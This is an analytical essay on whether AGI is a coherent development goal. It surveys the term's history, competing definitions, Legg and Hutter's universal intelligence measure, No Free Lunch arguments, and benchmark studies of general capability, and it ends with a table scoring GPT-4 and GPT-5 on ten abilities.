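# Is "working on AGI" a coherent goal? Direction, values and leadership in AI development

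## What do developers mean when they say they are working on AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which handles a single kind of problem. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could do nothing else without substantial reprogramming. Several frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day) describe AGI as their goal, and companies and governments argue over who will reach it first. But researchers disagree about which tasks count, and some doubt that AGI should be defined by task performance at all.

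Two developers could both tell their investors that they are working on AGI while pursuing different goals. The first might be automating paid office work. It collects records of how accountants, paralegals and claims handlers do their jobs, trains a system on those records, and counts the jobs the system can now do. The second might want a system that can work out the rule behind an unfamiliar puzzle from three or four examples, even if it had no marketable skills. Each can cite a respectable published definition of AGI. Yet the first could automate every job on its list without making what the second would consider progress toward AGI.

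### Where the phrase came from

The goal of building AGI is older than the term. The founders of AI in the 1950s wanted machines with human-level intelligence, but most of the field later settled for narrow systems, according to *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012).

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, wrote of "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper about weapons, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud's fear was that a country able to automate its arms production, through advanced AI or self-replicating molecular machines, could build up so quickly that no rival would dare to start second. So the phrase made its first known appearance in a warning about an arms race. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path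 to AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, quote the definition: systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, and that are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where people would otherwise have to do the thinking. (When Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, quoted the same sentence for the same company, the words "industrial or military" had dropped out.)

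Gubrud's usage did not spread. A few years later, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI. Their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel tells this story in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, which dates the suggestion to "2002 or so" and the book to 2005. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, give 2001 and 2007. Neither Goertzel nor Legg knew of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel was lukewarm about the phrase and remains so about its individual words. He concedes that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, and that outside abstract mathematics nobody has a totally clear idea what "intelligence" means. But the main alternative, "strong AI", already had a meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it for the thesis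 that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind.

Legg later co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, and co-wrote both DeepMind papers above. OpenAI's mission, set out in its 2018 charter, is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...".

OpenAI's more recent usage is looser. At a press briefing for the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and said that it no longer triggered anything in a contract. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, relays these remarks from a press report and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, makes the milder complaint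 that the meaning of a once technical term has slipped. Siegler's conclusion probably goes too far as a description of everyone who uses the word, since many researchers have tried hard to define it. But it seems fair to the briefing, because none of the quoted remarks refers to OpenAI's own definition, which includes a standard for measuring AGI.

### Goal, milestone or direction

Some of the confusion is about whether AGI is a goal, a milestone or a direction. For a new runner, finishing a marathon in October is a goal, because the runner wants to do it and it will be clear whether it happened. Running the first ten kilometers without stopping is a milestone, which shows how far the training has progressed but need not matter to the runner otherwise. Training for endurance instead of sprinting is a direction. It has no end point, and it is separate from the rate of improvement, since two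 people can improve equally fast, one toward marathons and the other toward the hundred meters.

Writers on AGI use the word in all these ways. OpenAI treats it as a goal that a project can come close to and then achieve. Burnell and colleagues call it a "critical milestone". Morris and colleagues describe human-level intelligence as a "north-star goal" for much of the field, but they recommend attending to the path rather than to any single endpoint, which makes it sound more like a direction. The north star is an odd image for a goal, because sailors use it to steer towards a destination they have already chosen. The direction of AI development means which abilities, uses and safeguards the effort goes into, as distinct from how fast capability grows. "More general" gives only a little information about direction, because a developer still has to choose which of many new abilities to work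 on next.

### Doing tasks and learning them

Most published definitions of AGI can be classified by whether the system must do tasks or learn them, and by the range of tasks involved.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by what a system can do, specifically in paid work. Morris and colleagues see two merits in this definition: it doesn't depend on how the machine works inside, and economic value offers something to measure. But they point out that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity or emotional intelligence, have no well-defined price. A system might also be capable of a job that law or custom keeps it from doing, so it would have the capability without producing the economic value.

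Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, had proposed a similar "employment test" in 2005. To pass, AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes his suggestion that researchers measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do. Nilsson then softened the test to count jobs that machines could automate, whether or not anyone has automated them, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear on their own, as making buggy whips did. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, favored this test. Its *What is AGI?* (2013) proposes listing economically important jobs and writing a vocational exam for each, like the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's license. The post concedes that this is a bit unfair, since probably no single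 human could pass them all.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, rejected skill as the measure of machine intelligence. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine, because a developer can produce as much skill as it likes with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A strong human chess player, by contrast, must have learned the game, and the learning is what impresses us. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Over a chosen scope of tasks, a system rates higher if the tasks are harder to generalize to from its past experience, and lower if it needed more prior knowledge and experience to learn them. Suppose two programs with no built-in chess knowledge reach the same rating, one after fifty million practice games and the other after five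 hundred. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's measure the second showed far more intelligence.

Chollet built a benchmark to go with the definition. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare AI systems. Chollet's consists of abstract puzzles that require little besides the basic knowledge humans are thought to start life with. Murray Shanahan had also emphasized learning in a 2015 book on the technological singularity, where he wrote that an AGI need not start with any particular skill, so long as it "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human".

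Morris and colleagues tried to have both. Their "Levels of AGI" is now mainly of historical interest as a rating of systems, but other writers still argue with the scheme. One axis is generality, with two values, narrow and general, where "general" means a wide range of non-physical tasks *including* learning new skills. The other axis is performance, measured against adults who have the relevant skill:

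- Emerging: equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th
- Exceptional: at least the 99th
- Superhuman: better than everyone

"Levels of AGI" rates a general system by the minimum level it reaches on most tasks, so excelling at a few does not raise its rating. It rates the leading chatbots, as of September 2023, as Competent at writing short essays and simple code but Emerging at most other tasks, and therefore as "Emerging AGI" overall. It classes DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist, as Superhuman but narrow.

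The scheme also shows how much the older definitions differ. Morris and colleagues match Legg's early description of AGI (a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do) to the Competent level, and OpenAI's charter to the Exceptional level, two levels higher. They admit that they have not specified which tasks make up the range, or what share of them a system must master. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, raise a more basic objection to treating generality as all-or-nothing, and propose five grades of it. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues grade how well a system performs, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade how many tasks it has mastered and how varied they are.

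| | Range: paid work | Range: mental tasks generally |
|---|---|---|
| **Must do the tasks** | OpenAI's charter; Nilsson's employment test | Legg's early description |
| **Must learn the tasks** | Nilsson's advice on method | Shanahan; Chollet |
| **Must do both** | | Morris and colleagues |

Nilsson appears twice because his test differs from the advice he gave with it. In the passage Adams and colleagues quote, he argued for "educable" systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, and against automating jobs one by one with special-purpose systems.

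That advice suggests how the two questions are related. A developer can cover a fixed list of jobs by collecting enough data about each one, though the resulting system may be hopeless at anything else. But if the list is open and includes next year's jobs and jobs nobody has thought of, no one can prepare the system for all of them, so it will have to learn. Morris and colleagues make roughly this argument for including learning in their definition. The two imaginary developers therefore disagree less as the range of jobs gets wider and less predictable. With a fixed list of office jobs, they disagree about as much as they could, and this would affect how they spend money. One would buy records of work, while the other would see a system that needed so many records as a sign of failure.

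### Three claims that critics run together

People who object to AGI as a goal usually have at least one of these in mind:

- AGI is an incoherent concept.
- AGI is a poor guide for AI research, even if the concept is coherent.
- The direction of development, and the values behind it, matter more than who leads (that is, which company or country has the most capable AI at a given time).

Any of them could be true while the other two are false, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

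The charge of incoherence comes in its bluntest form from a critic whom Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, quote as calling AGI "a meaningless concept, an emperor with no clothes". Taken one at a time, the definitions in the table don't deserve this. One can dislike the charter's definition and still know roughly what would satisfy it. What the table does support is a weaker charge, that the word has too many meanings, so that two people who agree on "AGI" may have agreed on nothing. (There is also a deeper version of the charge, on which general intelligence is not a single quantity at all, and a precise formula such as Legg and Hutter's "universal intelligence", which scores an agent across every computable environment, does not by itself dispose of that.)

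The concept of AGI might be a useful guide even if it is muddled. MIRI answered the complaint that AGI is ill-defined by pointing out that people did useful work on numbers and self-driving cars before they had precise definitions of either. At a 2009 workshop in Knoxville, Tennessee, Adams and colleagues set out to draw a roadmap to AGI. They admit that they had neither a well-defined starting point nor an agreed destination, but they produced a list of requirements and seven test scenarios. This shows that people can do orderly work towards a vaguely defined goal, though not that the goal helped them. People who think the concept is muddled can also still care a great deal about who leads. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends that policymakers stop waiting for AGI, which has no clear finish line, and instead track three capabilities: sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology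 and fully autonomous AI research. A government could take that advice and still believe that everything depends on which country gets those capabilities first.

People can agree on what AGI means and still disagree about whether to pursue it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives one of the more exact definitions but argues against building AGI. Under its definition, the system must match or beat human experts at nearly every intellectual task while working on its own, learn efficiently, and apply what it learns in one field to another. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also think that better definitions would not make AGI a good goal. They argue that the field needs many specific goals rather than one grand one, and that the word now carries so much cultural weight that it feeds hype "no matter how well or poorly defined". They allow that someone might repair the concept and ease these problems,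 and they do not oppose unifying goals on principle, noting that strong consensus may be crucial for the climate crisis. Adams and colleagues thought AI research did need a shared goal, so that scattered groups could compare results. They saw the lack of a common framework as the greatest obstacle to progress, apart from the technical and theoretical problems. The two groups disagree about whether a field does better with one target or several, which no definition of AGI would settle.

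The claim about direction and leadership can hold even if AGI is both a clear concept and a good goal. OpenAI's charter, written by people who believed in that goal, illustrates this. OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The clause puts more weight on the winner's values than on which organization wins. But the charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient, so OpenAI plainly thought that leading mattered too.

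"Value-aligned" in that promise describes an organization, whereas alignment in the technical sense means making an AI system pursue the aims that people intend for it. The definitions in the table barely cover technical alignment. Morris and colleagues come closest, since they want a test of AGI to include knowing when to ask a human for help, which they consider necessary for alignment. Burnell and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten faculties, such as perception, memory and reasoning. They don't count a system's "propensities" among these, including how willing it is to take risks and how well its behavior fits human values.

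## Is general intelligence one thing that a machine can have more of?

A developer who promises "more general" AI seems to assume that generality comes in amounts, like temperature, so that either one of two systems has more of it or they tie. A well-known formal definition does rank systems this way, but only after someone has decided how much each kind of problem counts. The scores of current AI models also look like evidence for the assumption, but they can't show how much each kind of problem should count. Some critics go further and argue, less convincingly, that general intelligence is impossible or that even humans lack it.

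### Legg and Hutter's measure

The formal definition comes from Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and found a common core, the ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then defined each part of this phrase mathematically.

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them with observations and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, always guessing one is the best policy. If they are biased, an agent that keeps count can discover this and change its guess. Almost any game, test or job fits this pattern. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, and the environment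 determines what earns it.

The formula is:

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment. The sum includes every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance, so long as the total reward on offer never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
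- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of description halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts about a thousand times as much as one that needs 20 bits.

The environments have to be weighted, because infinitely many of them can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose to favor simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, for example, although there is a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Legg and Hutter wanted agents that prefer simple hypotheses in this way to score well on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*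 (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

The measure ranks some simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue earns a great deal of reward at chess, but chess takes many bits to describe and Deep Blue earns little anywhere else, so its score is very low. A crude learning program scores higher. It keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, and takes that action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. AIXI, a theoretical agent, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity, and plans perfectly. No computer could run AIXI. Computers also can't calculate K exactly, so the formula is a definition and not a test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge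 that building a practical test from it "is not straightforward".

Still, a definition can answer the charge of incoherence without being practical. If Υ is well defined, general intelligence is one quantity, and machines can have more or less of it.

### How to reverse a ranking

But K depends on the programming language. (Legg and Hutter use a "reference machine", an idealized computer that runs the programs, but a language is easier to picture.) A card game takes only a few bits to describe in a language that has a built-in command for shuffling and dealing.

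Suppose for simplicity that there are only three environments. In the first, the agent earns reward by alternating between two buttons. In the second, it must give up a small reward now for a larger one next turn. The third is a card game. With invented numbers, two agents might compare like this:

| Environment | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward | Weight in language 1 | Weight in language 2 |
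|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating buttons | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1/4 (2 bits) | 1/16 (4 bits) |
| Delayed reward | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1/8 (3 bits) | 1/8 (3 bits) |
| Card game | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/16 (4 bits) | 1/4 (2 bits) |

In language 1, agent A scores 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.0125 = 0.2625, and agent B scores 0.1 + 0.075 + 0.05 = 0.225, so A is more intelligent. In language 2, A scores 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15, and B scores 0.025 + 0.075 + 0.2 = 0.3, so B is twice as intelligent as A, although the agents and environments have not changed.

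Legg and Hutter's partial defense against this problem is that a program in one language can be translated into another by adding at most a fixed number of bits, so changing the language can change any weight by at most a fixed factor. But in the example no weight changes by more than a factor of four, and the ranking still reverses. Legg and Hutter conceded that the relative intelligence of two agents can depend on the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple.

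Eight years later, Hutter returned to the question with Jan Leike in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), and they describe their results as "entirely negative". They imagine an environment where one first move leads to no reward ever, and any other leads to full reward forever. They set it up so that the move AIXI would make is the one that leads to no reward, and then choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. AIXI, the supposedly perfect agent, now scores close to 0, while any agent that makes a different first move scores close to 1. Similarly, if the heavily weighted environment withdraws all reward from an agent that ever departs from some chosen behavior, that behavior scores almost as high as possible. The chosen behavior can be anything a computer could carry out, including doing nothing.

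Leike and Hutter agree that these reference machines are unnatural, but they had no satisfactory account of what would make a machine natural. The obvious reply, that the reference machine should be a natural one, needs such an account. Markus Müller had earlier tried favoring machines that other machines can easily simulate, but the probability distribution this required turned out not to exist. Another idea is to allow only machines whose programs translate easily to and from some standard machine, but this leaves open what the standard machine should be.

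One way to compare agents without weighting environments is to call one agent more intelligent than another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that, across all computable environments, no agent is more intelligent than any other by this standard. Wherever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards the first agent's action and punishes the second's.

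So Υ can give a precise ranking once someone chooses what to count, but the ranking isn't objective in the sense of being independent of that choice. Inflation is similar. People measure it even though the result depends on which goods statisticians put in the basket, and mathematics doesn't dictate the basket. Leike and Hutter's examples are also extreme, and they don't show that the reference machines anyone would seriously propose would give different rankings of Deep Blue and the crude learner. The choice matters most for close rivals with different strengths, which are the comparisons people argue about.

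### Does the No Free Lunch theorem rule out generality?

Critics of AGI also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorems. Suppose a program has to learn which of eight mushrooms are poisonous, and its data covers only seven of them. Two complete lists fit the data, one with the eighth mushroom poisonous and one with it safe. If every possible list is equally likely, any rule for guessing the eighth will be right half the time. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for programs that search for the best solution to a problem. If one search method does better than another on some class of problems, it does worse on average on the rest.

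The theorem assumes that all problems are equally likely, or something close to it. Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, state that all methods tie on average over a finite set of problems if and only if shuffling the answers of any problem in the set always produces another problem in the set. Real problems don't meet this condition. For example, shuffling the dates in a year of daily temperatures doesn't produce a plausible weather record. Real temperatures on neighboring days tend to be similar, and a forecaster can use that similarity to make better predictions.

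Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that he meant the equal-likelihood assumption only as a tool for comparing methods, never as a claim about the world. But he adds that showing some problems are more likely than others does not tell anyone which method to use. A method succeeds to the extent that it happens to suit the problems it meets. He gives the example of two scientists who test the same list of learning methods on held-out data. One then uses the method that did best, while the other uses the method that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, they do equally well. Nobody would follow the second scientist, which suggests that everyone already relies on some assumption about what the world is like, even though it is hard to write down.

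Whether one learner can do well at many things therefore depends on how much structure real problems share, which is an empirical question. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, offer evidence that they share a lot. Real datasets compress well, while random data are almost never compressible. At most one random string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. They also took tables of data from unrelated fields, such as advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged them as if they were pictures, and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks still found patterns that held up on new data. Language models, even untrained ones, were more likely to generate simple sequences than complicated ones. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a single flexible learner with a bias towards simplicity can handle a wide range of problems.

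There is some selection in this evidence, since people mostly collect datasets that they expect to be learnable. And a network that does respectably on airline delays need not be the best tool for airline delays. But the evidence is enough to show that the theorem doesn't rule out AGI in any of the usual senses. It rules out a system that beats every rival when averaged over every conceivable problem, nearly all of which are patternless noise. OpenAI's charter doesn't ask for that, and neither does Chollet. Legg and Hutter point out that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure either, because they don't weight environments equally. (Wolpert's warning does apply to them, since they still need a reason to think that their own weights suit the actual world.)

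### Are humans general?

The theorem reappears in a recent attack on the idea of AGI, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). Its best-known author is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was for years a leading AI researcher at Meta. LeCun had already called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*).

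Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence, usually treated as the model of generality, was specialized by evolution for surviving in the physical world. Walking feels easier to us than chess, but it is harder for machines. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the greatest chess player in history, yet ordinary programs beat him comfortably, so in their view he is good at chess only by human standards. They say we feel general because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

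Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered LeCun's podcast remarks in December 2025. According to The Decoder, he said that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but argued that the brain's architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He found it amazing that humans had invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

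Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they have confused anything, because they think humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain could compute anything in principle, people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

Both sides have picked a convenient standard. Being able to compute anything given unlimited time and memory is a very low bar, since a cheap laptop passes it and nobody would call the laptop generally intelligent for that reason. Measuring humans by the share of all possible problems they can solve sets the bar too high, because most of those problems have no pattern for anyone to learn. Each side's examples are better than its theory. People are rather poor at chess, a structured and learnable game, yet they have learned aeronautics, which evolution did nothing to prepare them for. Humans seem to be general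 to a considerable degree, over a range that neither side has specified.

Goldfeder and colleagues also set three tests for any definition of AGI. The goal must be feasible, the definition must be internally consistent (if it claims generality, it must really be general), and there must be a way to assess progress. They find that the popular definitions all fail. Legg and Hutter's fails on feasibility, because no finite system could be strong in all computable environments. Chollet's fails on consistency, as do Hassabis's and several others, mostly because they take humans as the standard of generality. OpenAI's charter fails on assessment, because checking it would take an ever-growing set of tests. (Their table lists the charter's wording a second time, credited to Morris and colleagues, and there it fails on consistency instead.)

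The objection to Legg and Hutter is mistaken, because their formula is a scale, and a scale can be useful even if nothing could reach the top. The objection about consistency is mostly about the word "general", and would disappear if everyone said "broad". Goldfeder and colleagues expect this reply, and answer that semantics matter a great deal when they shape a whole field's goal, since a field that mistakes humans for the limit of generality may end up merely imitating them. That seems right as a warning against imitation, but it doesn't apply to definitions such as the charter's, which require systems to outperform people.

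In place of AGI they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to tasks beyond human reach "that have utility". They measure progress by how quickly the system learns new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they don't call it general and don't want to use humans as the standard of comparison.

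But the proposal relies on a judgment of what is important. Their summary restricts even the human tasks to "anything important that we can do". They say that they have not yet defined utility, mention economic value and societal agreement as possible criteria, and call the choice "largely orthogonal" to their argument. The choice may be orthogonal to the argument for specialization, but it affects how progress is measured. Suppose one system learns a new laboratory technique in a day and a new language in a month, and another does the reverse. Which one adapts faster depends on how much each skill counts, just as it did for the two agents and the card game. Replacing AGI with adaptability therefore still requires someone to decide what is important, and who that should be is a question about values.

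Goldfeder and colleagues' other main argument is about resources. A system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks can spend almost nothing on each, so a specialist should outperform it. This argument works only if effort spent on one task does nothing for the others. They themselves note that training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks share structure and can hurt when they compete. Researchers can try to measure how much the tasks people care about have in common.

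### What benchmark scores have in common

The research group Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single index of capability. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the scores behind that index. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation among models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of what is left, and so on. If the benchmarks measured unrelated abilities, no single sum would account for much of the variation.

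The first component captured about half of the variation. Every benchmark had a positive weight in it, and the weights were fairly similar even though the tests included science questions, competition mathematics and programming. So models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Epoch AI also compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, a surprisingly small drop.

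Psychologists have long known of a similar pattern in people. Those who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Legg and Hutter point out that *g* is simply a statistical correlation, and that intelligence could still have several parts.

Part of the correlation between AI benchmark scores may come from the passage of time. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* similarly warns that correlations will look higher for benchmarks that cover a long period, since "models separated by years differ on almost any task". Epoch AI also filled many gaps in the data behind the component analysis with estimates based on similar models, which might make the scores look more orderly than they are.

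The second component was much weaker, and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer, but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI thinks this pattern reflects Anthropic's focus on programming and similar work.

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why one component explains so much. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance at tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Olympic results follow something like the contingent pattern. Countries that win many medals in swimming also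 tend to win many in athletics, more because of their population and wealth than because of any single athletic gift.

In the deep world, working on AGI would be a coherent goal in a strong sense, because there would be one thing to work on. In the contingent world, a developer has to develop each ability separately, and "more general" is shorthand for a long list of abilities that somebody has to choose. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, and thinks the large sums that developers spend on specialized training data may be stronger evidence. But it considers the question open, since training on specialized data might also improve performance elsewhere. Testing models on unusual tasks that weren't in their training data could provide more evidence, but outsiders don't know what that data included.

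Even in the deep world, it would be hard to say *how much* more general one model is than another. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale of AI capability has equal intervals like those of the Celsius scale. The intervals on Epoch AI's index depend on modeling assumptions, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same amount of improvement as a rise from 140 to 150.

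### Uneven abilities

Even with a strong common factor, models aren't equally good at everything. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, they succeeded on an average of 85.8% of the groups.

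Some of that drop would occur even if errors were random, since a model that was right 99% of the time would get all sixteen answers right only about 85% of the time. About 73% of the wrong answers were visual perception mistakes, often about the positions or number of objects. Across 19 categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so models tended to do worse where people did better. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy.

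Kelly and colleagues wrote their questions to trip up models and kept only those that at least one leading model got wrong, so the exam doesn't measure how common such failures are in ordinary use. The gap is also closing. Under the strict standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passed 30.5% of the visual groups, and its successor, Fable 5.2, passed 62.4%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 90.2% of the visual groups, compared with 98.3% for mathematical and algorithmic questions.

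This unevenness is consistent with Epoch AI's finding. Epoch AI asks whether models that are better at one task are also better at others, while Kelly and colleagues ask which tasks are hard for models in general. If every new model improved a little at both algebra and counting mugs, the two scores would be highly correlated, even if all the models were very good at algebra and very bad at counting mugs.

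### Do general models now beat specialized ones?

In several areas, general models haven't lost to systems built for a single purpose, though they should have if specialization wins, as Goldfeder and colleagues argue. Epoch AI notes that language models trained on largely unsorted web text overtook the specialized programs that had dominated language processing. Kelly and colleagues list recent achievements of large language models in research mathematics, a field that also seems suited to specialized systems. These include formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. They also list a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a programming contest. The mathematical results only partly support the case for generality, because the formalization was in Lean, a specialized language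 that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

Robots are a harder case for general models. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller specialized for movement. *Robot-Use Agents*, a post from MIT, adds that language models are slow between commands and may be less reliable than established robotic systems, though its author expects these problems can be overcome.

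The best example on the other side is AlphaFold, which Goldfeder and colleagues cite as proof of what a system can achieve by concentrating on one problem. They think one AI should fold proteins and a different one should fold laundry. But they allow an exception for a general system that specializes internally, for instance by sending different questions to different parts of its network. That exception makes their claim hard to refute, because any generalist that beats a specialist could be described as specialized inside. The claim is still useful as practical advice to concentrate resources on the tasks that matter, though whether a single general model is a good way to do that seems to vary by area.

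### Which tasks should count

Even if one factor explained nearly all the variation in benchmark scores, this wouldn't show which tasks should count towards general intelligence. A component analysis weights a task by how its scores vary among models and move with scores on other tasks, not by how much people care about it. If every model failed equally badly at calming a frightened patient, the scores on that task wouldn't vary, so it would contribute nothing to the common factor, even if it were the most valuable task tested.

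Epoch AI likewise gives harder benchmarks more influence, and infers their difficulty from the models' results. It notes that a highly specialized model may score low on its index despite being very capable in its own domain. Legg and Hutter's formula also gives Deep Blue a low score, as a measure of breadth should. But a laboratory that needs to know a protein's shape has good reason to ignore the index.

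The statistics also depend on which tasks researchers choose. The ADeLe Team, which promotes a different approach to evaluation, complains that an overall benchmark score depends on "an arbitrary distribution of task items", and a factor computed from those scores has the same problem. Researchers write benchmarks for abilities they find interesting and can grade easily, so there are many tests of mathematics and programming. If they had instead written dozens of tests of nursing and plumbing, there might still be one dominant factor, but a different model could rank first.

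## Can anyone tell whether AGI has been reached?

People can work towards something vague as long as they can tell whether they are getting closer. A student of French may have no definition of fluency and still know that conversations go better this year than last. AGI could be a workable goal in the same way, even if researchers never agree on which tasks should count. But two groups of researchers assessed leading models within four months of each other and reached very different results. One rated the best model it assessed a little over halfway to AGI, and the other concluded that AGI already existed.

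### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the lower figure. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models.

To turn the definition into a score, they borrowed Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew from a century of statistical work on test results. They took ten broad abilities from it and gave each one 10 points. They then scored two OpenAI models:

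| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around flights and a meeting | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
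| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

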